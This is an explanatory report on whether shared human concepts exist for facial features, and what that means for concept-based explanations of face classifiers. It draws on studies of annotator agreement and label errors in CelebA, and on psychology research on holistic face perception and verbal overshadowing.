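# Do human-understandable concepts exist for facial features, and what does this limit in concept-based explanation?

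## What a concept-based explanation needs from its concepts

Concept-based explanation is a group of machine-learning methods that describe a neural network's behaviour in terms people already understand. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until it does its task well on a set of examples, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading those numbers. Concept-based methods therefore use terms such as "striped" for a network that recognises zebras, or "bone spur" for one that grades X-rays of knees.

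Researchers have developed concept-based explanation methods largely on photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects, which people have plenty of suitable words to describe. Neural networks also estimate age, classify expressions and check identity from faces, and it is much less certain that people have suitable words for facial features. People disagree about whether a nose is pointy, and they can recognise a friend at once without being able to say how. If people share no term for what a network responds to in a face, an explanation in shared terms will either omit it or describe it wrongly.

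### A face that looks young

An image classifier is a network that sorts images into categories. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents a method for finding out what such classifiers respond to, and one of its cases is a classifier for perceived age. Suppose a classifier like this takes a photograph of a woman's face and outputs a 0.9 probability that she looks young, and she asks why.

A heat map, the older kind of answer, colours each pixel by its estimated importance, usually based on how strongly the output reacts to small changes in that pixel. If the area around her eyes lights up, she knows where the evidence lies, but it could be the lack of wrinkles, the size of her eyes, her make-up or the soft focus. *Explaining in Style* makes this criticism of heat maps in general, saying that they deal badly with properties that have no fixed place in the image, such as size and colour, and that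 they mark areas that matter without showing how those areas would have to change. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) adds that people tend to find in such maps whatever they already believed.

An explanation in words might be "young, because the skin is smooth, the hair has no grey and the eyes are large for the face". She can dispute that, or test it by finding photographs of people with smooth skin and grey hair and seeing how the classifier labels them. But the explanation relies on much more than the heat map did. She and its author must mean the same thing by "smooth", the classifier must respond to smoothness and not to something that merely accompanies it, and the explanation must not leave out any large part of the decision.

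### Concept, attribute, feature

The research literature has no single definition of a concept. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) review several and adopt the most common one, which defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, such as an entry in a lexical database. Ghorbani and colleagues say a concept is difficult to define precisely and instead list desirable properties: different people should attach similar meanings to a concept, its examples should look alike, and it should matter for the network's prediction.

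In this report, a *concept* is a property that people can recognise consistently and refer to, by a word or by agreed examples. Requiring a word seems too strict, because a concept may be visually clear but hard to put into a word, as participants were told in the instructions for a user study in *FaCT* (2025), a paper on tracing network decisions to concepts. The definition also doesn't require a concept to be important for a network's prediction, because an investigator ought to find out whether the network uses it.

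An *attribute* is a property that the makers of a dataset asked annotators to mark on each image. A *feature* is a pattern that a network computes internally, whether or not people have a word for it. (Psychologists also use "feature" for the eyes, nose and mouth, which are called "parts" here.) The *concept vocabulary* is the set of concepts that an explanation may use. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) uses a similar term, "attribute vocabulary", for the list of attribute terms for which somebody will train models. Listing an attribute does not make it a concept, so such a list is a concept vocabulary only to the extent that its attributes are concepts.

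"Young" shows how a concept, an attribute and a feature can differ. It is an attribute in CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs with forty yes-or-no labels per face. It is plainly a concept when the choice is between a six-year-old child and an eighty-year-old man, but annotators must also label faces of about forty, and they may draw the line in different places. A network trained on these labels will develop some feature that predicts them, but that feature may track skin texture, heavy make-up, or the lighting that photographers favour for young actresses. It would then fit the attribute quite well without matching what anybody means by "young". Some concepts also never became attributes. Most people could probably sort faces by how tired they look, but a dataset has no label for tiredness unless somebody thought to ask for one.

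Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, point out that the properties an expert lists may not separate images as a machine represents them, and that divisions that do separate them well may not correspond to anything a person can name.

### Agreement, use and coverage

A concept-based explanation works only if people agree on when each concept applies, the network uses something that matches each concept, and the concepts together cover enough of what the network does.

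Researchers can measure agreement without looking inside a network. *ConEx* (2026), a paper on concept-level heat maps, describes a study in which participants see an image with one concept highlighted and choose the matching explanation from five candidates. They also describe each concept they recognise in a word or two. The researchers then compute how similar participants' descriptions of the same concept are, and how much they differ from descriptions of the other concepts.

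People sometimes disagree only because the question is too coarse. Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012) point out that "smiling" can be hard to mark yes or no, and propose ranking images by the strength of the property. Two annotators who disagree about whether a faint smile counts may still agree on which of two people is smiling more. Another common remedy is to discard the disputed cases. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained detectors for 65 attributes, including "Youth". They gave each labelling job to three workers and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This yields clean training data but removes the faces on which people differ, and the finished detector will still score faces like them.

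People may disagree about what a term means even when it matches what the network uses and covers what it does. Suppose one annotator with a firm private idea of "fresh-faced" labels the whole training set, and the network learns a feature that reproduces her judgements and determines nearly every decision. Someone else who is told that the classifier detects fresh faces will picture different people and misunderstand how it classifies them.

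For a network to use a concept, one of its features must match the concept and its output must depend on that feature. A network may register grey hair but ignore it when estimating age. Use can be the only requirement that fails. Suppose the older people in a dataset were photographed with older cameras, and the classifier responds to film grain. Everyone agrees on what grey hair and wrinkles are, and in this dataset both accompany grain so regularly that they predict almost every output. The explanation "old, because grey and wrinkled" is still false, but the error shows only when someone submits a new, grain-free photograph of a grey-haired man.

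Looking for concepts that a network uses does not ensure that people will agree on what those concepts are. *FACE* (2025) seeks concepts that are faithful to a network's decisions, but leaves to future work whether people find them understandable. Its title is an acronym, and it covers image classifiers in general.

Coverage has a standard measure. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call it completeness. They split a network into an early part, which turns the image into an internal representation, and a late part, which turns that representation into an answer. They then reduce the representation to a handful of concept scores, train a small extra network to rebuild the representation from those scores, feed the result to the unchanged late part, and see how much accuracy survives:

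completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full network − accuracy of guessing)

If the full classifier were right on 90% of faces, the rebuilt one on 70% and a coin toss on 50%, completeness would be 20/40, or one half. An artificial case in the same paper shows why a list of important concepts may not be enough. In it, a network's answer depends on whether the number of yes-or-no properties present is odd or even, and each property is independently present half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the properties can only guess the answer, so completeness is 0. Adding the last property raises it to 1. Faces are unlikely to work like that, but the example shows that having nine of ten concepts does not guarantee a completeness of nine tenths.

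The measure counts agreement with the correct labels, so a vocabulary could score well by reproducing the network's correct answers while missing its characteristic mistakes. This matters for faces because the woman in the photograph may want those mistakes explained.

An explanation can fail on coverage alone when it is true but accounts for little of the classifier's output. "No grey hair, no wrinkles" may name two agreed concepts that the classifier does use, while most of the probability comes from the proportions of the face. Adding concepts helps only up to a point. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that a concept set has to be sufficient for the task and also small enough for a person to inspect.

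### Where the concepts come from

Concepts can be built into a model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network on images labeled with both concepts and the final answer. The network predicts the concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone, so a user can correct a wrong concept and see the answer change. Training requires a full set of concept labels. Knab and colleagues explain that if the set omits something the task requires, that information is either lost or encoded in the predicted values of other concepts, which is called leakage.

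Another way is to test a trained network for concepts that the investigator chooses. The investigator collects images with and without the concept and looks for a direction in the network's internal space that separates them, called a concept activation vector. Moving the representation slightly along that direction shows whether the output changes. Koh and colleagues observe that the test cannot find a concept the network never learned. It also cannot reveal a feature that nobody thought to test for.

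The remaining approach discovers features first and names them afterwards. The method of Ghorbani and colleagues cuts images into segments, groups the segments that produce similar activity in the network, and ranks the groups by their influence on the prediction. Sparse autoencoders, a more recent tool, express the network's internal representation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Lee and colleagues say such methods are complete by design but may produce groups that mean nothing to people. Somebody also still has to attach the names by hand. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), this naming can go wrong because a discovered feature may be very abstract, poorly defined, or a mixture of several meanings.

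### Why faces are a hard case

Much of the everyday vocabulary for objects refers to parts that are either present or absent, such as the logo that a police van has and a baker's van lacks. Faces rarely differ in this way, because nearly all of them have the same parts in the same arrangement. In *A Review and Clarification of the Terms “holistic,” “configural,” and “relational”*, a survey of the psychology of face perception, Piepers and Robbins (2012) distinguish the basic layout, eyes above nose above mouth, from variations in spacing and position within it. The layout helps a viewer detect that something is a face, while the small variations help to tell one face from another. These variations are matters of degree, for which ordinary language has mostly vague adjectives such as "wide" and "high".

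Spectacles, hats and beards are exceptions because they sit in one place and are more or less present or absent, so an explanation that needs only those concepts faces no special difficulty. Age is at the other extreme. In one of the models that Piepers and Robbins review, viewers judge age by combining several parts and spacings, so it has no single location. *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (2019), a study of face recognition networks, argues that the standard concept test suits discrete properties, such as a particular colour or pattern, but does not carry over directly to age or the angle of the head, which vary continuously and have no location.

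Psychology also lacks a settled vocabulary for faces that explanation methods could use. Researchers broadly agree that people process faces "holistically", meaning more as wholes than they do most objects, but Piepers and Robbins found no consensus on what the word covers, or on whether the whole includes the shapes of the individual parts.

### Three things "no concept exists" can mean

The claim that no concept exists for a facial feature can mean that no word exists for it. *A Crowdsourcing Procedure for the Discovery of Non-Obvious Attributes of Social Image* (2014) gives the example of someone who has never heard of minimalism but can still rank pictures of living rooms by how minimalist they are. *PACO* (2023), a dataset of object parts and attributes, dropped "shape" from its list because annotators said differences in shape were often very hard to describe, though they could evidently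 see them. On the definition above, a concept exists in such cases as long as people can agree on examples, and an explanation can show those examples when it has no term. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) goes further and proposes coining new words, because long descriptions in existing words are cumbersome and do not combine easily with other words.

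Kumar and colleagues suspected that many cues to identity are hard to describe concisely, so they trained "simile" classifiers, which score how closely a mouth or nose resembles that of a particular reference person. This is an appealing way to describe features that have no name, and people do talk about faces like this. But the classifiers are trained on photographs of the reference person and photographs of other people, without any human judgements of resemblance. It remains an open question whether viewers would agree that a stranger's mouth looks like the reference person's.

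"No concept" can also mean that a word exists but people do not agree on its use. *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd* (2015) observes that "open" can describe a door, a stretch of countryside or a peep-toe shoe, and that people form "schools of thought" about such words. If each school is consistent, the word covers several concepts, and an explanation could specify which one is meant. If individuals contradict even themselves, there are no distinct concepts to separate. The label alone does not show which is the case. In Parikh and Grauman's procedure, an annotator looks at images arranged along a division the machine has found and either names the property or rejects it as unnameable. Parikh and Grauman state explicitly that different annotators need not agree on the name.

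In the worst case, a network may respond to pixel patterns too fine for any viewer to notice. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) argues that a distinguishing feature must be perceptible before it can be intelligible. Neither a new word nor a set of examples would help, because images with the pattern look the same to people as images without it.

An annotator could leave a discovered feature unnamed for any of these reasons, but further tests can distinguish them. If only the word is missing, several people who have seen a few examples should sort new faces in the same way. If people don't agree on the concept, they will sort the faces differently, though each person may sort consistently. If there is nothing to see, they will do no better than chance at telling which of two faces has more of the feature.

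## CelebA's forty face labels and how far annotators agree on them

Researchers who explain face classifiers often take the terms for their explanations from CelebA. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built the dataset, in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, to train networks that predict attributes from photographs. It contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph has forty labels, from "wearing hat" to "attractive", for a total of just over eight million. *Attention IoU* (2025), an analysis of biases in the dataset, describes it as still among the most widely used benchmarks for face recognition and image generation. If people agree on when the forty attributes apply, CelebA provides a ready-made vocabulary of concepts for faces.

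The CelebA paper says that a professional labelling company labelled the images, but it gives neither the company's instructions nor any estimate of how consistent the labels are. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), an essay on automated beauty contests, reports more detail from emails with Ziwei Liu, the dataset's first author. Fifty paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, did the labelling over three months. The essay's estimate that each person labelled about 70 images an hour doesn't fit these figures. Split among fifty people, the 202,599 images come to about 4,050 each, which would take little more than a week at that rate. Unless several people labelled each image, the pace was probably nearer eight images an hour. At forty labels per image, that is about one label every ten seconds, which is fast but plausible.

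### Two annotators and a thousand faces

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, report what they call the first systematic analysis of these labels. In the first step, which did not use the original labels, two annotators independently marked all forty attributes on the same 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA images, cropped to the face. The table below groups the attributes by kind and gives the number of images on which the two disagreed.

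| Kind of attribute | Disagreements per 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| Accessories | eyeglasses 3, hat 14, necktie 27, necklace 49, earrings 50 |
| Facial hair | goatee 16, mustache 22, no beard 34, sideburns 105, five o'clock shadow 110 |
| Hair on the head | bald 18, gray 37, blond 101, bangs 150, receding hairline 178, black 232, brown 284, wavy 299, straight 369 |
| Mouth and expression | mouth slightly open 17, smiling 141 |
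| Skin and make-up | lipstick 133, heavy make-up 181, rosy cheeks 217, pale skin 237, bags under eyes 284 |
| Fullness of the face | double chin 58, chubby 110 |
| Shape or size of a part, or of the whole face | bushy eyebrows 158, big lips 206, big nose 286, narrow eyes 394, arched eyebrows 406, oval face 466, pointy nose 490, high cheekbones 512 |
| The person as a whole | male 23, young 169, attractive 377 |
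| The photograph | blurry 118 |

Twelve attributes reached 95% agreement, meaning 50 disagreements or fewer. They are the five accessories, three kinds of facial hair, "bald", "gray hair", "mouth slightly open" and "male". None of them describes the shape of a facial part. Of the attributes that do, "double chin" came closest to 95%, with 58 disagreements. The words a person might use to tell one clean-shaven man from another, such as those for his nose, eyes and cheekbones, mostly had among the lowest agreement. Wu and colleagues call the results for high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face essentially random.

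The few disagreements about accessories mostly came from uncertainty over what the label covers. In all three disputed eyeglasses images, the person had pushed the glasses onto their head, and one annotator counted that as wearing them. The hat disputes were mainly about scarves and visors. A one-sentence instruction would have settled most of these cases.

The 95% threshold isn't corrected for chance, which makes agreement on rare attributes look better than it is. In a sample of 10,136 images that Wu and colleagues used for a later test, CelebA's labels mark about 3% of faces as bald. Two people who each called a random 3% of faces bald would disagree on only about 59 images in 1,000, nearly meeting the threshold by chance. The actual figure of 18 disagreements per 1,000 is much better than chance, but it is less impressive than the 17 for "mouth slightly open", where about half the labels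 are yes and chance would produce about 500.

For the labels with the lowest agreement, the counts cannot show whether the annotators were guessing. Suppose both annotators could order faces perfectly from flattest to highest cheekbones, but one said yes to the top 80% and the other to the top 30%. They would disagree on half the images even though they shared the same concept. Two people answering by coin toss would also disagree on about half. Having annotators rank the faces, as Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues proposed, would distinguish these cases, but Wu and colleagues did not try it, and their table doesn't show how often each annotator said yes.

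Different thresholds certainly explain some of the disagreement. In the same sample of 10,136 images, CelebA's labels mark about 12% of faces as having narrow eyes. If both new annotators had said yes that rarely, they could have disagreed on at most about 240 images, even if they never said yes to the same one. They disagreed on 394, so at least one of them must have applied the label much more broadly than the original labellers did.

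The threshold for "attractive" may also depend on whose face it is. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, sorted the attributes into bundles that tend to occur together and assigned each image to the bundle it matched best. In the bundle that combines youth, make-up and jewellery, 75% of the faces labelled female are also labelled "attractive", against 28% of those labelled male. In the bundle that combines age, facial hair and neckties, the rates are 6% for female faces and 10% for male faces. These figures don't prove that labellers would have judged otherwise identical faces differently, because images within a bundle still differ in many ways and few women fall into the second bundle. But they suggest that someone who reads "attractive" in an explanation needs to know which standard the labellers applied.

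### The same face labelled twice

Two annotators are very few, and they were not the people who made CelebA. Wu and colleagues' second experiment instead checks the original labels against each other. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) notes that the same image very often appears in CelebA several times with a slightly different crop, compression or contrast. Wu and colleagues searched for pairs that a face recognition network scored as nearly identical, then inspected them and removed those that were two different shots, such as one with the mouth closed and one with it open. That left 5,068 pairs showing the same face in the same instant. Both copies should have the same label for "pointy nose", whatever the term means.

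Every attribute contradicted itself on some pairs, from 10 for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy nose. To allow for rare and common attributes, Wu and colleagues compare each count with chance:

inconsistency = (pairs whose labels differ) / (pairs expected to differ if labels were handed out at random)

The 5,068 pairs contain 10,136 images, of which 2,798, or 27.6%, have the label "pointy nose". If labels were assigned at random at that rate, the two copies in a pair would get different labels with probability 2 × 0.276 × 0.724, or about 0.40, which gives 2,026 pairs. Dividing the 860 pairs that actually differ by 2,026 gives 0.425, the score in the paper. The paper's text describes the denominator as the number of pairs expected to agree, but that must be a slip, because that number is 3,042 and would give a score of 0.28. A score of 0 means perfect consistency, and a score of 1 means the labels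 are no more consistent than random ones.

"Pointy nose" has the worst score of any facial attribute. Of all the labels, only "blurry" scores worse, at 0.529, and two copies of a photograph can actually differ in blur. "Oval face" scores 0.290, "narrow eyes" 0.265 and "attractive" 0.193, while "male" scores 0.005.

What a low score shows depends on whether the same person labelled both copies, and neither Liu and colleagues nor the 2017 essay explains how the images were divided among the fifty workers. If the company assigned them at random, the same person labelled both copies about one time in fifty, and the scores measure agreement between people. If it assigned batches sorted by celebrity, the same person may have labelled both copies, perhaps minutes apart, and the scores measure how consistent each person was. Pointy nose does badly either way, but worse if the labellers were the same,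 because individual annotators then gave the same face different labels.

A dataset's makers can plan ahead to avoid this uncertainty. For *SCUT-FBP5500* (2018), a collection of faces rated for beauty, 60 volunteers scored faces from 1 to 5 and saw about a tenth of them twice. Volunteers whose first and second scores did not match well enough had to rate again. Researchers can therefore distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who have no settled opinion, which is impossible with CelebA's published labels.

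### High cheekbones

The two new annotators disagreed about high cheekbones more than any other attribute, on 512 of 1,000 images. Yet the original labels differ on only 343 of the 5,068 duplicate pairs, about 7%, for a score of 0.136, which is better than the score for neckties. Whoever made the original labels seems to have followed some rule that the new annotators did not infer from the words "high cheekbones".

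Smiling probably explains much of this, since a smile pushes the cheeks up. Park and He report a correlation of 0.683 between the labels "smiling" and "high cheekbones" across the whole dataset, one of the strongest between any two attributes. Each label applies to about half the images, so this correlation means that the two labels match on about 84% of them. Two copies of a photograph show the same smile, so annotators who went by the smile would label the cheekbones consistently without judging bone structure. The new annotators evidently didn't both go by the smile, because they disagreed about smiling on only 141 images.

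Smiling doesn't fully explain the cheekbone labels, though. The two labels differ on 16% of images. If those differences were random, about a quarter of the duplicate pairs would have contradictory cheekbone labels. Only 7% do, so the labellers were also responding to something else, and fairly consistently.

Photographs of the same person in different moods offer another check, because cheekbones don't change with mood. Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, trained a network on CelebA's labels and ran it on 9,376 photographs of 293 people outside the dataset. They scored each attribute from 0, if all of a person's photographs got the same answer, to 100, if the answers split evenly. High cheekbones scored 47.83, so on average about a quarter of a person's photographs went against the majority. Big nose scored 0.53. This fits the idea that the high cheekbones label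 tracks expression more than bone structure, but the evidence is rough. Eyeglasses scored even higher, at 63.71, which seems more than people putting on and taking off their glasses would explain. Also, a network that nearly always answers no to "big nose" would score close to 0 even if it had learned nothing about noses.

A later re-annotation suggests that the rule remains hard to guess from the words. In *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, Lu and Zhong (2024) asked LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, a yes-or-no question about each attribute on 1,000 CelebA photographs. Its answers matched the original labels on 970 images for eyeglasses but only 592 for high cheekbones. Two human reviewers then relabelled the disputed images. On cheekbones they agreed with the model 224 times and with CelebA 184 times, so CelebA's labels matched the new human judgement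 on these images slightly less often than random guesses would.

Reviewers agreed with CelebA's pointy-nose labels more often in this test than Wu and colleagues' results would suggest, siding with the original label on 235 of the 283 disputed images. This may be partly because the model rarely labeled a nose as pointy. Never labeling one as pointy would match CelebA's labels about 72% of the time, and the model matched 71.7%. In that case, the disputed images were mostly ones CelebA had marked as pointy, and the reviewers usually agreed. People may agree on which noses are clearly pointy but disagree about ordinary ones. Lu and Zhong don't say whether the reviewers could see the competing answers, which might have swayed them.

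### Careless labels and unclear definitions

A label can contradict a careful second opinion because the labeller made a mistake or because the attribute's name allows two answers. More care prevents mistakes, but it doesn't resolve disagreement about an attribute with no agreed boundary. Wu and colleagues' third experiment estimates how many labels are wrong. It covers only the twelve attributes on which their annotators had reached 95% agreement, because the researchers had no dependable right answers to compare with for the other 28.

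For each of the twelve attributes, they drew at least 500 images that CelebA labels yes and at least 500 that it labels no. Two people labelled these images independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, 57.4% of the yes labels for "goatee" were wrong, as were 55.8% for "necklace", 43.4% for "bald" and 30% for "necktie". For "no beard", the errors were in the no labels, 39.2% of which were wrong, so CelebA records beards on many people who have none. For "eyeglasses", 3% of the yes labels and 0.4% of the no labels were wrong.

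The paper gives inconsistent error rates for "mouth slightly open". They are about 20% for yes labels and 2% for no labels in the abstract, but 1.6% for yes and 20.9% for no in the results table and discussion. The table must be right, because when Wu and colleagues later corrected this attribute across the dataset, the number of yes labels rose from 97,942 to 127,932, which means that many open mouths in CelebA had been labelled closed.

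The attributes with the highest error rates have fewer wrong labels overall than some more common attributes. For "bald", 43.4% of the yes labels are wrong, but so few people are bald that these errors affect only about 1.3% of all images. A labeller who made one mistake per hundred faces could produce nearly that many. The 20.9% error rate for "mouth slightly open" applies to half the dataset, so it affects more than a tenth of all images.

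If labellers had made their mistakes about open mouths at random, independently for each copy in a duplicate pair, the measured error rates would imply contradictory labels on roughly 970 of the 5,068 pairs, but only 178 pairs have them. Most of the wrong labels must therefore be wrong on both copies, which means the labellers were applying some standard of their own, whether all fifty shared it or each worker had a different one.

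We can only guess what that standard was. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) used the original and corrected labels to test a method for training on biased data. They found that the errors correlate with the labels "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "blurry". Perhaps some labellers marked a toothy smile only as "smiling" and kept "mouth slightly open" for parted lips without a smile. The blurred images may have been hard to judge.

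Wu and colleagues suggest several causes for the high error rates, though they acknowledge that they are speculating. Short stubble makes it unclear whether someone has a goatee or a beard at all. "Bald", "gray hair" and "mouth slightly open" have ambiguous definitions. For necklaces and neckties, the original labellers may have seen the whole photograph, whereas the auditors saw only the cropped face and counted a necklace outside the crop as an error. If so, the labeller made no mistake, and the label is wrong only for someone who works with the cropped images. Errors in labelling eyeglasses are the most likely to come from carelessness, because almost nobody disputes what eyeglasses are.

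Earlier and later checks also found many errors. In one cited by Wu and colleagues, Terhörst and colleagues had three people examine 100 images per attribute and found that errors tend to be in labels that mark an attribute as present. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on the labels and looked for images where its prediction confidently contradicted the image's label. They estimated that over 30,000 CelebA images have at least one wrong label. Many of the images they flagged had errors in "no beard".

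That estimate is probably too low. Wu and colleagues changed about 30,000 labels when they corrected "mouth slightly open" alone. An automatic search like this is good at finding labels that break the dataset's usual pattern. But if the labellers consistently called a certain kind of open mouth closed, the classifier learns to do the same, and the search misses the error.

### What a written definition settled

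To correct CelebA's "mouth slightly open" labels, Wu and colleagues first had to define the term. Their definition depends on whether the lips touch, but a mouth also counts as open if a glass, cigarette or straw sits between lips that otherwise touch. If a microphone hides the mouth, the annotator chooses a third answer, "information not visible". CelebA's original labellers did not have this option, so they had to answer yes or no even when they could not see the mouth.

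Wu and colleagues then relabelled about 60,000 images by hand and used groups of classifiers, with manual spot checks, for the rest. They removed 166 images as unusable and gave 797 the new third answer. The correction changed a net 30,000 labels from no to yes, while their own error estimate had predicted about 20,000. They don't explain the difference. The rule about straws and cigarettes may account for a little of it, and the classifiers, which they aimed to keep below 5% error, may have added mistakes.

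Correcting the labels also changed what networks learned. Networks trained on the original labels matched about 94% of the original test labels but only about 85% of the corrected ones. On average, heat maps showed a focus on the mouth for networks trained on the corrected labels, but no particular focus there for networks trained on the original labels.

Some images stayed unsettled because nobody can tell from a small or dim photograph whether the lips touch. This is a limit of the photograph, since the definition is clear about what one would need to see. Before anyone wrote the definition, two annotators working from the bare name had agreed on 983 of 1,000 images. They already had the concept, and the definition only clarified its boundaries and made the labels consistent with it.

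"Pointy nose" is much harder to define. Noses taper by degrees, and no visible event like lips meeting separates the pointy ones from the rest. Someone could set a cut-off for the angle at the tip, which would make the labels perfectly repeatable. *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity* (2022) does something similar for "attractive". It computes several geometric measures of attractiveness for each CelebA face and turns each measure into five new yes-or-no labels, one for each of five ranges. Identical measurements always get the same labels, but people who hear the word may not pick out the same faces. Training annotators with a written manual can bring their judgements closer to such a rule, as professions that describe faces for a living have found, but readers without that training must rely on the word alone.

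## Recognising faces without being able to describe them

To label a nose as pointy, an annotator has to judge it separately from the rest of the face. The poor agreement on CelebA's labels for noses and cheekbones may come from vague words, but it could also have a more basic cause, that people do not perceive faces part by part. Someone may be able to tell two faces apart at a glance every time without being able to say how they differ. Psychologists have studied both what people perceive in faces and what they can describe, with different kinds of evidence for each.

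### A nose with and without its face

In 1971 Bradshaw and Wallace asked people to compare pairs of faces assembled from a kit of parts. People noticed a difference faster when more parts differed, and the researchers concluded that viewers check faces part by part. Tanaka and Farah (1993), in *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, pointed out that this doesn't follow, because faces that differ in more parts also look more different as wholes. A viewer who compared only overall impressions would also notice the difference faster.

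Tanaka and Farah's own test relies on memory. If people remember a face as a set of separate parts, they should find it fairly easy to recognise one part on its own. If they remember it as an undivided whole, which is what "holistic" means here, they should find a part much harder to recognise on its own than in the face.

Twenty students learned the names of six male faces, which the researchers had composed on a computer from three pairs of eyes, three noses and three mouths. Each part appeared in two of the six faces, so no single part identified a face. In the test, students sometimes saw two noses and had to say which was Larry's. At other times they saw two whole faces that differed only in those noses, and had to say which was Larry. The whole faces therefore contained no extra information for making the choice, and guessing would be right half the time in both versions. The students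 also learned a set of scrambled faces, with the parts in the wrong places. For comparison, two further experiments with twenty students each used upside-down faces and houses, whose parts were doors and windows.

| What the students had learned | Correct with the part alone | Correct with the part in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Normal faces, first experiment | 62% | 73% |
| Scrambled faces | 71% | 64% |
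| Normal faces, second experiment | 65% | 74% |
| Upside-down faces | 64% | 65% |
| Normal faces, third experiment | 65% | 77% |
| Houses | 81% | 79% |

Only normal, upright faces showed a reliable advantage for the whole. The advantage looks larger once we allow for guessing. Students would score 65% if they knew the answer 30% of the time and guessed otherwise, and 77% if they knew it 54% of the time.

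People do know something about noses on their own, since the students chose the right isolated part more often than chance. The students did not do reliably worse with isolated parts from normal faces than with those from scrambled ones, and the two kinds of face differed reliably only when they saw them whole. Tanaka and Farah therefore lean towards the view that people have an additional representation of the whole face, which may exist alongside representations of the parts. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) count the experiment among the strongest evidence for holistic perception but doubt that a single, unified template underlies it.

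The word "nose" names something people can see and to some extent remember, but part of what a nose contributes to recognition depends on how it combines with the rest of the face. A concept vocabulary that only listed parts with an adjective for each would leave out that combination. It is less certain how much this matters outside the laboratory, because the faces were simple composites and the students worked from memory, whereas a person reading an explanation usually has the photograph in view.

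### Describing a robber

Tanaka and Farah's students never had to describe a face in words, but some of the participants in Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) did. All the participants watched a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber while the others did an unrelated task, and all of them tried to find him in a line-up of eight photographs. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had not described him picked the right man, compared with 38% of those who had. The researchers named this effect "verbal overshadowing". *At a loss from words*, a later chapter on the effect, suggests that if a memory of a face contains more than words can express, describing the face may block access to the rest of the memory.

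Later studies often found smaller effects, so dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment with the original video and line-up, following a common plan (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014, *Registered Replication Report*). One group spent five minutes describing the robber and were told to include all his facial features. The others listed countries and their capitals.

The plan mistakenly had participants describe the robber straight after the video, then do a twenty-minute crossword before the line-up. In the first of the original experiments, the filler task came before the description. A participating laboratory noticed, and before anyone had analysed the first results, the organisers decided to add a second round in the intended order. In the first round, with 31 laboratories, describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 4.0 percentage points (95% CI 0.9 to 7.2). In the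 second, with 22 laboratories, it lowered them by 16.3 points (95% CI 12.1 to 20.5). The original experiments with roughly matching orders had found drops of 22 and 25 points.

The effect is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on timing. In the first round, no laboratory could have distinguished its own result from zero, and the effect appeared only when the organisers pooled the data. The organisers cannot say which delay matters, because changing the order of the tasks lengthened the gap between seeing the face and describing it, and shortened the gap between describing and choosing.

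Describing a face may make people more cautious about choosing, which could explain the participants' errors without a clash between words and images. When people in the control group failed to pick the robber, they were more likely to pick somebody else, while describers who failed were more likely to answer that he was not there. Describers may have become cautious because they noticed how little they managed to write down. The robber was in every line-up, so answering that he was absent was always an error. Alogna and colleagues say that line-ups without him would help to distinguish caution from a damaged memory.

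The experiment tests how writing a description affects the writer's memory, whereas an explanation has to be useful to its reader, so even a damaged memory wouldn't prove that faces are indescribable. A more direct test would give the descriptions to people who had never seen the video and measure how often they chose the robber. The replication does show that spending five minutes trying to describe every feature didn't help people recognise a face they had just seen, although going over something in memory usually helps people retain it. If their words had captured what they recognised him by, one would expect at least a small benefit.

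### Similarity without named axes

Psychologists can study what people perceive in faces without asking for any description. Valentine (1991), in *A Unified Account of the Effects of Distinctiveness, Inversion, and Race in Face Recognition*, proposed treating each face as a point in a space with many dimensions, now known as face space. Faces that look alike lie close together. If one face has coordinates a₁ to aₙ and another has b₁ to bₙ, the simplest measure of how different they look is the ordinary distance between the points:

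distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

Faces are most densely packed around the average of all the faces a person has seen, and distinctive faces lie further out, where they have fewer neighbours. A poor view of a face, such as an upside-down one, puts its point slightly in the wrong place. In a crowded region the misplaced point may land nearer to somebody else's, so turning faces upside down should impair recognition of typical faces more than of distinctive ones. Valentine's experiments confirmed this, as Valentine, Lewis and Hills (2014) recount in *Face-space*.

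Valentine and colleagues write that the original theory specified neither the nature nor the number of its dimensions, and they mention face width, the distance between the eyes, age and masculinity as candidates. The theory works without named dimensions because rotating the axes of a space leaves every distance in it unchanged.

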